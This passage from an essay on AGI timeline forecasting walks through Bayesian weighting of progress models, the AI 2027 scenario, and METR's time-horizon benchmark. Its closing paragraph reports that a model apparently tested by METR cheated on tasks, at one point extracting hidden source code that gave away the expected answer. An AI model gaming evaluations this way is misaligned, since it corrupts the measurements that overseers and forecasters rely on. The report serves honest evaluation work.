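The short hypothesis gets about twice the probability of the middle one, even though it covers only four years rather than ten. The percentages depend on the assumptions, and better software would make all the dates earlier. But any sharp slowdown makes AGI less likely per year after it than before it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numerical predictions with events and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the same transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before counting AI's own contribution to research, they expected progress to be slower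 than this, because they thought training compute and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly. So people with short timelines also take these limits seriously, and differ from this model mainly in thinking that automated research will make up for them.

The main reason to doubt the model is that progress could speed up without more computing power if AI researchers find ways to get more out of the same chips. METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that something like this has begun. But researchers need chips to test their ideas. Under Cotra's square-root rule, ten times the labor with the same chips for experiments makes software improve only about three times as fast, and less than that once the easy ideas are gone. Anthropic's acceleration also happened while computing power was still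 growing, so it is weak evidence of what automated researchers could do without new chips.

In this model, a 2026 release looks much the same whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2055, because progress is still fast in both cases. Benchmark scores and coding uplift climb quickly until about 2030 and then flatten, as does reliability if it depends on larger models. Revenue reflects progress, but it also affects when the slowdown comes because it pays for the next round of chips. AI companies can delay the slowdown if their revenue keeps growing severalfold a year, while a year of flat revenue would bring it forward.

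### Missing abilities

Another possibility is that today's AI lacks certain abilities that skilled work requires. This model's inputs are a list of the missing abilities and a guess at how hard each is to develop. AGI arrives when researchers develop the last one, so it can be far off even if most are fairly easy. Suppose five abilities are missing, and each has an independent 50% chance of being developed by 2030. The chance of having all five by then is about 3%. If each has an 87% chance by 2040, the chance of having all five by then is about 50%.

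Independence is a strong assumption. If one discovery would solve all five problems, the chance by 2030 returns to 50%. Automated researchers that could work on every problem at once would have a similar effect.

Ege Erdil has long argued for late dates. In the 2023 dialogue, his median was 40 years away, or about 2063. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, together with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). By then, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, 23 years earlier than his 2023 median. The real change may be larger, because full automation sounds like a harder test than replacing remote workers, the test used in 2023.

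Erdil's reasons have shifted too. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil put AGI about three decades away, and one theme was that even reasoning models lack the intelligence of animals. In a discussion published by Epoch AI, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who expected AI to transform the economy much sooner, disagreed largely about how to interpret AI's uneven abilities. In the November conversation, Erdil said that the main disagreement with Kokotajlo was over a "software-only singularity", in which AIs use a roughly fixed supply of chips and human data more and more efficiently, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

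People can doubt today's AI without predicting a late date for advanced AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thinks that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, but now expects superintelligence by 2030. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, argues that they lack a model of the world and cannot plan. Yet in 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", while warning that it could take much longer.

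Coding uplift is a good test of this model. If AI does some share of an engineer's work instantly and the engineer does the rest at the old speed, then:

uplift = 1 / (1 − share of the work that AI does)

AI that does 90% of the work gives an uplift of 10, and AI that does 95% gives 20. If missing abilities leave even 6% of the work to humans, uplift never reaches Kokotajlo's threshold, however fast the AI is at everything else. Uplift would rise quickly for a while and then level off. The full AI Futures Model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, which rules this out.

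Benchmarks are less informative, because this model allows high scores on any test that doesn't need the missing abilities. Erdil's median is 2040, yet he expects that during 2027 AI will become able to beat any video game on Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Sarma and colleagues suggest checking whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more also improve on unfamiliar problems. Reliability should also be uneven under this model of progress. In a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work than those without it on tasks within its range, but did substantially worse on tasks outside it. Revenue can still grow quickly if companies find enough tasks within AI's range.

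Kokotajlo replies that limitations such as AI's need for huge amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI automates research. On the strongest version of the missing-abilities view, this won't happen, because AI also lacks the creativity to invent its own replacement. METR's assessment doesn't settle the disagreement because much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

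Advocates can also easily protect this model from evidence. If they replace each ability on the list once a release demonstrates it, no release can count against the model. Forecasts like Erdil's for 2027 are valuable because they prevent this.

### Learning from the real world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting organizations to restructure around it are separate steps, and the later ones are slow. In their model, the pace depends on how quickly organizations change, how much regulators allow, and how much damage mistakes can do. They have since written a joint essay with members of the *AI 2027* team about where the two camps agree.

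If AGI is defined by what AI can do, slow adoption delays it only if AI needs real-world experience to become good at many jobs. Companies developing driverless cars, for example, needed years of driving to find and fix rare failures, and could put more cars on the road only as the cars became safer.

Suppose AI needs ten rounds of use, failure and correction to reach professional standard in an occupation. In software, a round might take a week, since a program either passes its tests or doesn't. In auditing, it might take a year, since some errors show up only in the next year's accounts. Starting in January 2027, AI would reach professional standard in software by spring 2027 and in auditing at the end of 2036. If auditing needed 15 rounds, AI would get there at the end of 2041. The LEAP test requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date AI passes it depends on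 the slowest one.

Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for AGI. Sarma and colleagues say that economic skeptics differ on when AI will become capable, but expect it to transform the economy in the 2040s or later. For a likelihood ratio, this model belongs under the long hypothesis only if slow feedback limits what AI can do, as in the auditing example.

It predicts a growing gap between AI's progress in software and its progress in other work. Benchmark scores and coding uplift at AI companies can rise about as fast as in the AI Futures Project's model, because companies can easily generate tests and check code. Reliability in other jobs improves slowly, after AI has been in use there for some time. Revenue from accountants or hospitals should therefore lag behind revenue from programmers, which can grow fast.

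The evidence on how quickly AI is changing work is mixed, and much of it is old. Research in Denmark found minimal effects on the labor market through early 2024, before today's AI agents existed. Economists also disagree about how to interpret a small effect, since electricity took decades to raise productivity and then raised it a great deal. People who expect rapid change point out that much more capable AI might adapt to each workplace, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems, which earlier technologies could not. That would weaken the model considerably, but it would require AI that learns quickly from little experience, one of the abilities that skeptics say is missing.

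### Deliberate slowdown

AGI could also arrive late because people decide to delay it. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The inputs here are the chance of such an agreement and its start date, strictness and duration.

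A mild slowdown would hardly affect the date ranges. Suppose one begins in mid-January 2027, when Kokotajlo's August medians put the Automated Coder about 16 months away. At half pace, the Automated Coder would arrive around October 2029. It would arrive after 2030 only if the agreement cut the pace to about a third from then on, and after 2040 only if the pace fell below a tenth, which is close to a complete pause lasting 14 years.

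Published forecasts often leave this possibility out. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, makes a similar assumption in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) when he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

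A forecast that assumes the fastest pace has to be combined with the chance of a slowdown:

P(by 2030) = P(no slowdown) × P(by 2030 | no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by 2030 | slowdown)

In August, Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, assuming the fastest pace. If there is a 25% chance of a slowdown strict enough to prevent that, the overall probability is 0.75 × 0.60 = 45%.

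Many people doubt a long slowdown could happen, because a company or country that slows down alone loses its lead. The temptation to break an agreement is also greatest near the end of a race. These are good reasons to give the model a low weight, but they don't change what it predicts.

Until an agreement takes effect, this model makes the same predictions as trend growth with automated research, though it may give alarming releases a higher probability, because governments and companies are unlikely to stop AI that disappoints everyone. If AGI is late because people became frightened in 2027, AI was probably very capable in 2026. After the slowdown begins, benchmark scores and coding uplift level off, but revenue and everyday reliability can keep rising as companies improve and sell the AI they already have.

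### Dates without a mechanism

Some forecasts give dates for AGI but don't predict releases along the way. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, sets aside most of what people know about AI. It works out what someone should believe if they know only that researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956 and have not yet succeeded. AGI here means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

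In the simplest version, each year is a trial that may or may not produce AGI. The probability of success is unknown, so each failure lowers the estimate slightly. If the first year's chance was 1 in 300, the chance in the next year after n failures is:

P(AGI next year) = 1 / (300 + n)

After 70 failed years through 2026, this gives a probability of about 1 in 370 for AGI in 2027. Over longer periods, the probability is about 1.1% by the end of 2030, 2.6% for 2031 through 2040, and 96% for later or never. Davidson also counted trials by the amount of research or computing power instead of years, which gives higher probabilities because both have grown so fast. Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

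This is a reasonable way to get prior odds, but it can't supply a likelihood ratio for a model release. The only observation it uses is whether AGI arrived in a given year. Whether a new model scores 10% or 90% on a hard benchmark, the year still counts only as another year without AGI. Someone could add a rule about benchmark scores, but any difference in likelihood between the short and long hypotheses would come entirely from that rule.

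Davidson's later model, from 2023, includes a mechanism: it simulates how AI speeds up AI research. The speedup depends on how easily AI can replace human researchers and how fast hardware gets cheaper. Inputs like these connect the date of AGI to things people can measure beforehand.

### The predictions side by side

Few advocates of these models have published forecasts for all four kinds of observation, so most entries below are inferred from the models' mechanisms. The models' predictions are most similar for benchmark scores over the next year or so, which makes a high score weak evidence for any one model over the others. Their predictions differ more on whether coding uplift passes 20 and whether AI becomes reliable outside software.

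| Model | Dates | Benchmarks | Coding uplift | Revenue | Everyday reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend growth plus automated research | August medians for the Automated Coder from 2027 to 2030; earlier since November | Rise faster and faster | About 11 by the end of 2027 and 20 in 2028, on Kokotajlo's August medians | Grows five- to sevenfold a year at first | Rises quickly, starting with code |
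| Growth that runs short of inputs | Before the slowdown or long after it | Rise fast until about 2030, then slowly | Rises fast, then flattens | Has to keep growing fast to pay for more chips | Improves with larger models, then stalls |
| Missing abilities | Erdil's median for full automation is 2040 | High on familiar tasks, low on unfamiliar ones until a breakthrough | Levels off, probably below 20 | Grows where AI already works well | Very uneven between tasks |
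| Learning from the real world | Set by the slowest occupation, perhaps after 2040 | High, but a poor guide to real jobs | High at AI companies | Fast in software, slow elsewhere | Improves over years of use |
| Deliberate slowdown | After 2040 only with a near-total pause | Rise fast, then level off | Rises fast, then levels off | Can keep growing after capability stops | Can keep improving after capability stops |
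| Davidson's priors, by calendar year | About 1% by 2030 and 96% after 2040 or never | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

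## Giving each model a weight within each hypothesis

Most models of progress give some probability to every date range. In the example where growth runs short of inputs, AGI had a 23% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 65% chance of arriving after 2040 or never. That model is therefore part of both the short and long hypotheses, and a forecaster has to work out its share of each. This share is the model's weight, P(M|H), the probability that model M is right if hypothesis H is true.

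The weights follow from how probable each model is overall, P(M), and how probable each date range is if the model is right, P(H|M), so nobody needs to guess them directly.

### The weight formula

There are two ways to calculate the probability that a model and a hypothesis are both true. Starting from the model gives P(M) × P(H|M), and starting from the hypothesis gives P(H) × P(M|H). These products are equal, so dividing both by P(H) gives:

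P(M|H) = P(H|M) × P(M) / P(H)

P(H) is the sum of P(H|M) × P(M) over all the models. The formula for the weights is Bayes' rule again, with the date of AGI as the observation. If we learned that AGI will arrive by 2030, that would be evidence about which model is right.

In an invented example, there are only two models, F for fast progress and S for slow progress, and each has a prior probability of 0.5. Later sections use the same numbers.

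| | Short (by 2030) | Middle (2031–2040) | Long (after 2040 or never) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if F is right | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probability if S is right | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Overall probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| F's weight | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| S's weight | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

For the short hypothesis, the calculation is:

P(short) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25

P(F|short) = 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 0.8

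It may be easier to picture 1,000 possible worlds, 500 for each model. AGI arrives by 2030 in 200 of the F worlds and 50 of the S worlds, so F accounts for 200 of the 250 short-timeline worlds. It also accounts for 150 of the 500 long-timeline worlds.

A weight is easy to confuse with the probability it comes from. The probability is the 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2030 if F is right, while the weight is the 80% chance that F is right if AGI arrives by 2030.

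The weights depend on the models' prior probabilities. Suppose a second forecaster accepts every date in the table but gives F a prior of 0.2. F's weight drops to 0.5 within the short hypothesis and to about 0.1 within the long one. The two forecasters can then get different likelihoods for the same AI release under the same hypothesis, even though they agree about what each model predicts.

### Getting the numbers from people

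People often have a feeling about when AGI will arrive before they have thought about models. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a forum post by a Metaculus employee working with Rajashree Agrawal, describes how to connect the two. In its example, an expert first gives an event a 10% chance. The expert then estimates how likely a related development is, and how likely the event would be with and without it. These estimates imply a 13% chance for the event, so the expert has learned something about their own beliefs.

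The same could happen with the invented numbers. Someone might first think that the short hypothesis has a 15% chance and then notice that their beliefs about F and S imply 25%. They would have to change either the 15% or one of the numbers used to calculate the 25%.

The post also warns that people divide the possibilities differently. One forecaster may treat automated research as a single model, while another distinguishes worlds where research needs many more chips from worlds where it doesn't. The post suggests that each of them forecast using the other's list, which would at least show whether they disagree about the probabilities or about which possibilities to consider. There is little evidence that the method makes forecasts more accurate, since the post's only test was a small tournament that judged how informative people's intermediate questions were.

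### Picturing a typical advocate

The weights should come from these calculations, not from picturing a typical advocate of each hypothesis. People who expect AGI by 2030 mostly believe in fast progress, and people who expect it after 2040 mostly don't, so a forecaster who pictured them might give F a weight of 0.95 within the short hypothesis, 0.5 within the middle one and 0.05 within the long one.

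The weights have to add back up to F's prior probability, and these don't:

0.95 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.39

The forecaster began by giving F a probability of 0.5. The chosen weights imply that if F is right, AGI has only about a 6% chance of arriving after 2040 or not at all, although the forecaster had put that chance at 30%.

In most of the missing worlds, progress is fast but something delays AGI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes one in detail, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan rather than predicting it, but thinks it is plausible enough to aim for. If AGI means superintelligence, the scenario falls just inside the middle hypothesis, and one more year of delay would move it into the long one.

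Delay could also happen without any agreement. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that automating AI research may not quickly lead to AI that beats experts at everything else, because developers may struggle to collect data in other fields. Tadepalli finds this plausible but has not studied it closely. METR's assessment of Anthropic is about the automation of AI research, so it isn't evidence about whether this obstacle exists. If it does, AI could speed up AI companies' research enormously in 2026 and still be unable to do an accountant's job in 2041.

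The advocate-based weights also give too little weight to slow models that finish early. For example, a single discovery in 2029 might supply every ability that today's AI lacks. In that case, AI releases in 2026 could look disappointing even though the short hypothesis is true. In the invented example, a fifth of the short worlds are S worlds, but picturing an advocate reduces their share to a twentieth.

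Real advocates have broader views than these caricatures. Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but Patel reports that Erdil also gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Such an AI would presumably pass most tests for AGI. So Erdil, though well known for late dates, gives the short hypothesis a probability of at least about 20%, with a good share of that on very fast progress.

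### Weights in published forecasts

One person's forecast can spread across all three hypotheses. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for the Automated Coder, assuming no deliberate slowdown:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
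| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's forecast gives the short hypothesis a little over half of the probability if the hypothesis is about the Automated Coder. It gives the long hypothesis between 10% and 39% if the chance per year never rises after January 2030. Halstead's forecast is easier to divide because it also includes an 80% chance by January 2035. Spreading the probability evenly between the known dates gives about 64% for short, 20% for middle and 16% for long.

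The weights could come from the simulations behind these dates, though not from the dates alone. The group runs its model many times with different inputs. To weight a quick doubling time for coding uplift within the short hypothesis, one could take the simulated histories in which the Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2030 and find the share that had a quick doubling time.

In November, Lifland and colleagues kept the simulated histories that matched METR's assessment. Those histories are a good source of weights for judging the next release, but using them to judge METR's result would count that result twice.

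Forecasters often also adjust a model's dates. Halstead got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model, felt this was too confident, and lowered it to 60%. Halstead then changed how much each simulated history counted to fit the new dates. In a simplified version with January 2030 as the only dividing line, each earlier history would count for 60/70, or about 0.86, and each later one for 40/30, or about 1.33. Because all the earlier histories are scaled by the same factor, each model keeps its share of them. The adjustment therefore changes the prior odds between early and late dates but not the models' weights within each hypothesis.

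Lowering the probability of a fast model has a different effect. Suppose the forecaster in the invented example wants to reduce the short hypothesis from 25% to 15%:

- If they shrink all the short worlds equally, F's weight within the short hypothesis stays at 0.8.
- If they reduce F's prior probability until P(short) is 15%, the prior has to fall to one sixth, and F's weight drops to about 0.44.

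Both forecasters would now report a 15% chance of AGI by 2030, but they would expect quite different AI releases if AGI is coming by then. So anyone who adjusts a model's dates should say whether they distrust the dates or the model.

### Three ways to set one threshold

The AI Futures Project also explicitly weights its three ways of setting the threshold for the Automated Coder, which use coding uplift, revenue and time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead run the model separately with each threshold, and each then mixes the three sets of results using their own weights.

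The paper gives coding uplift the most weight because its threshold seems clearer than those for time horizons and revenue, and because uplift seems to follow a more regular trend than time horizons as effective compute grows. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and they are more direct evidence about coding ability than revenue is.

These are prior weights, P(M), and the weights within each hypothesis can be quite different. Suppose a forecaster gives uplift 0.5, time horizons 0.3 and revenue 0.2. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

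| Method | Prior weight | Chance by 2030 | Chance after 2040 or never | Weight within short | Weight within long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | 0.5 | 75% | 10% | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Time horizons | 0.3 | 70% | 20% | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Revenue | 0.2 | 70% | 10% | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The methods nearly agree about 2030, so their weights within the short hypothesis are close to the prior weights. But the time-horizon method gets almost half the weight within the long hypothesis because it gives late dates more probability. The real method may well do the same, since people disagree strongly about whether growth in time horizons will speed up.

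In August, all three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. That seems reasonable if the main worry is a bad estimate of the threshold, but the agreement is weaker evidence that the whole model is right, because all three methods share an account of how AI speeds up research. The authors also acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results first.

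### Leaving room for missing models

Some probability has to go to the catch-all, for models nobody has written down. Lifland similarly adjusts for unknown mistakes in the AI Futures Project's model. The group says that its 2025 model's forecast for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, which Lifland now thinks looks more accurate. The adjustment in August 2026 was smaller because the group had tested its new model more thoroughly.

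A catch-all usually has a larger weight within the long hypothesis than within the short one. Suppose that in the invented example it gets a prior probability of 0.1, leaving 0.45 each for F and S, and that if it is true, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and an 80% chance of arriving after 2040 or never. Its weight is then about 4% within the short hypothesis and 15% within the long one. The larger weight makes the likelihood under the long hypothesis more uncertain.

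Factors missing from a model can also speed up progress. In January 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, but the median for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* attributes the earlier TED-AI median to the model leaving out AI's effects on hardware research and the wider economy, which Lifland expected to speed up the later stages.

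### Why a scenario is not a hypothesis

The short hypothesis includes every way that AGI could arrive by the end of 2030, while a scenario describes only one. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call their story "one of many possible futures". The AI Futures Project complains that, despite this caveat, The Guardian and other outlets implied that Kokotajlo and his colleagues were confident about 2027.

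The AI 2027 team thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI when they published the scenario in April 2025, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers might think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

A detailed story is also much less likely than the general claim it illustrates. If each of ten independent details has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Kokotajlo made this point about an earlier scenario in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). *AI 2027* even had to specify the AI's goals. Lifland recalls in *50* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the team gave those particular goals a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

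Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a typical history either. Lifland's example is a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome will never include one, yet over three years there is about a 67% chance of at least one:

1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.67

Scenarios are still useful for choosing weights. Kokotajlo says that writing out a possibility in detail sometimes shows that each step makes sense and sometimes reveals plot holes the writer can't fix. Either discovery could change the probability someone gives AGI by 2030 under a given model.

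They also give people predictions to check. For each numerical prediction in *AI 2027*, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the story, and the pace varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The overall figure also depends on the method of averaging. The February 2026 figure of about 65% came from averaging over categories of predictions, while a simple average of all the individual predictions gave 75%.

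By August, the group's estimate was 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The scenario begins in April 2025 and automates coding around the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At a constant pace, the date of the Automated Coder would be:

date = 2025.25 + 1.75 / pace

At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in the middle of 2027, and the full range runs from about March to October 2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. Even at 31%, it would arrive before the end of 2030.

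So progress being slower than *AI 2027* predicted does not by itself count against AGI by 2030. The 70–90% figure measures speed relative to that one scenario. A forecaster also needs the likelihood of that speed under each hypothesis, which is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is true. If most long worlds would have moved at less than half the scenario's pace, a pace of 70–90% would be evidence for the short hypothesis.

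Whether reality is ahead of or behind *AI 2027* can also depend on the measure. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that reality was five months ahead of the scenario in how much AI was speeding up AI progress. Three months earlier, they had found reality behind the scenario on most other measures.

One could turn the scenario into a model of progress by giving a probability to each possible pace. Each pace would imply dates for the scenario's events and certain benchmark scores along the way. Kokotajlo did a simple version of this in August, moving the forecast for the Automated Coder one month earlier because a 75% pace implied mid-2027. But at any pace, automated coding still leads to automated research and then to superintelligence. A forecaster would need other models for worlds where AI masters coding and then stalls, or where AGI depends on a discovery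 that the scenario doesn't include.

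## Describing a release as an observation

To get a likelihood from a release, a forecaster has to describe it as an event that clearly either happens or doesn't. The description needs to specify a quantity, a value or threshold, a time window, and who does the measuring. Nobody can calculate how probable "an impressive new model" was, because people would disagree about which releases qualify.

In January 2026, Cotra made a forecast that has all of these, for the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. A forecast like this gives a probability to almost any score METR could report. But it combines the worlds Cotra considers possible, including both those where AGI comes soon and those where it comes late. To calculate a likelihood ratio, we need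 a separate forecast for each hypothesis.

Omitting a small detail, such as the success rate, can make an observation ambiguous. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, copied from METR's report. The choice of tasks can matter even more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a general capability index to estimate that METR's 80% horizon would have been 26.7 hours on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work inside the company, which is therefore about 12 minutes. Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark the answers. A forecaster could calculate a likelihood ratio from either measure, as long as their models of progress predict that same measure.

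### Claude Mythos Preview on METR's benchmark

The LEAP survey that asked about AGI also asked forecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would achieve by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Only 7% of the time between the survey's opening and the end of 2026 had passed, but the record had already risen almost 90% of the way to the experts' median, measured in doublings.

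The experts' median was not very demanding. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December takes 1.18 doublings in 255 days, or one every seven months or so. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, which would have taken the record to about 5.8 hours. (That estimate is for 50% horizons, but METR finds very similar trends at 80%.)

LEAP also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. After Mythos Preview, the record was less than 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. Even at one doubling every seven months, it would get there in early 2027.

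The Mythos Preview result can be written as at least three observations:

- METR reports an 80% horizon above 3 hours by the end of 2026.
- METR reports one above 3 hours by May 11, three weeks after the survey opened.
- METR's record on May 11 is 3.1 hours, to the nearest tenth.

All three are true, but they can have different likelihood ratios. Suppose a forecaster's models give these probabilities for the record on May 11 (the numbers are invented):

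| Record on May 11 | Short hypothesis | Long hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 hours or less | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3.1 hours | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 3.2 to 4.0 hours | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| More than 4.0 hours | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Suppose also that the record passes 3 hours by the end of the year with probability 0.96 under the short hypothesis and 0.80 under the long one. The ratios of short to long are then:

Above 3 hours by the end of 2026: 0.96 / 0.80 = 1.2

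Above 3 hours by May 11: 0.30 / 0.10 = 3

3.1 hours on May 11: 0.03 / 0.02 = 1.5

The first ratio is close to one because the record was likely to pass 3 hours eventually under both hypotheses. The second is higher because such an early result had only a 10% chance under the long hypothesis. But most of the 30% chance under the short hypothesis was for scores above 4 hours, and Mythos Preview didn't score that high, so using the exact score lowers the ratio to 1.5.

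A forecaster who knows the exact score and date should use the third ratio, because the other two leave out some of that information. Rounding to the nearest tenth does no harm, because an interval half as wide would roughly halve both probabilities and leave their ratio about the same.

Few models of progress are precise enough to distinguish 3.1 hours from 3.3, so broad bands avoid false precision and may lose very little information. The band from 3.1 to 4.0 hours gives a likelihood ratio of 0.12 / 0.08, which is also 1.5.

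The forecaster has to choose the bands before seeing the score, because otherwise they could pick whichever description supports the timelines they prefer. Reporting that Mythos Preview passed 3 hours gives a ratio of 3, which favors short timelines. Reporting that it failed to reach 4 hours gives a ratio of 0.82 / 0.98, or about 0.84, which slightly favors long timelines.

The three-week window has a different problem because Mythos Preview was already public knowledge when the survey opened. On April 7, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a 50% horizon of 16 hours from the model's scores on other benchmarks. So whether METR reported a result by May 11 depended partly on how quickly its staff could finish the tests. And if METR's result was close to what the other scores implied, it added little for anyone who had already updated on those scores in April.

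### The benchmark in late 2026

METR's latest update came out on November 20. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, Cotra's January forecast gave a result that high about a 20% chance. The working-week figure isn't directly comparable to Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, which was measured at 80% success on an older set of tasks.

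The models did worse on the new tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A forecaster who had written down only "time horizon above 40 hours" would have recorded a success in November and missed the failure on judgment. The missing-abilities model predicts this kind of failure, so the forecaster should list it separately.

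### From capability to a reported score

Models of progress predict what AI can do, whereas the observation is a number that METR publishes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to do it. They then run the AI six times on each task and fit a curve to the results. In simplified form:

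P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which (t / h)^b equals one quarter. GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, and the two values imply that b is about 0.8, a gentle slope.

A model's measured time horizon depends on which tasks METR uses. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives older models' scores on the new set. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The statement "GPT-5 has a 50% horizon above three hours" was therefore false on the old tasks and true on the new ones.

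The change also cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues listed the switch to the new version first among their reasons for expecting an Automated Coder sooner. That is reasonable if the new tasks measure past progress better, as METR believes. But the switch corrects estimates of earlier progress, so a forecaster shouldn't count it as a development of 2026.

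Scores are also noisy, especially for the strongest models. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

Growth rates may be more reliable than scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data while allowing for errors in the human times. A large systematic error could multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. This suggests using "the horizon doubles in under four months" as the observation instead of "the horizon exceeds 40 hours". Task choice would still be a problem, since METR's own change of tasks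 moved the doubling time by 20%. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts, so an observation about such a model has to include the scoring rule.

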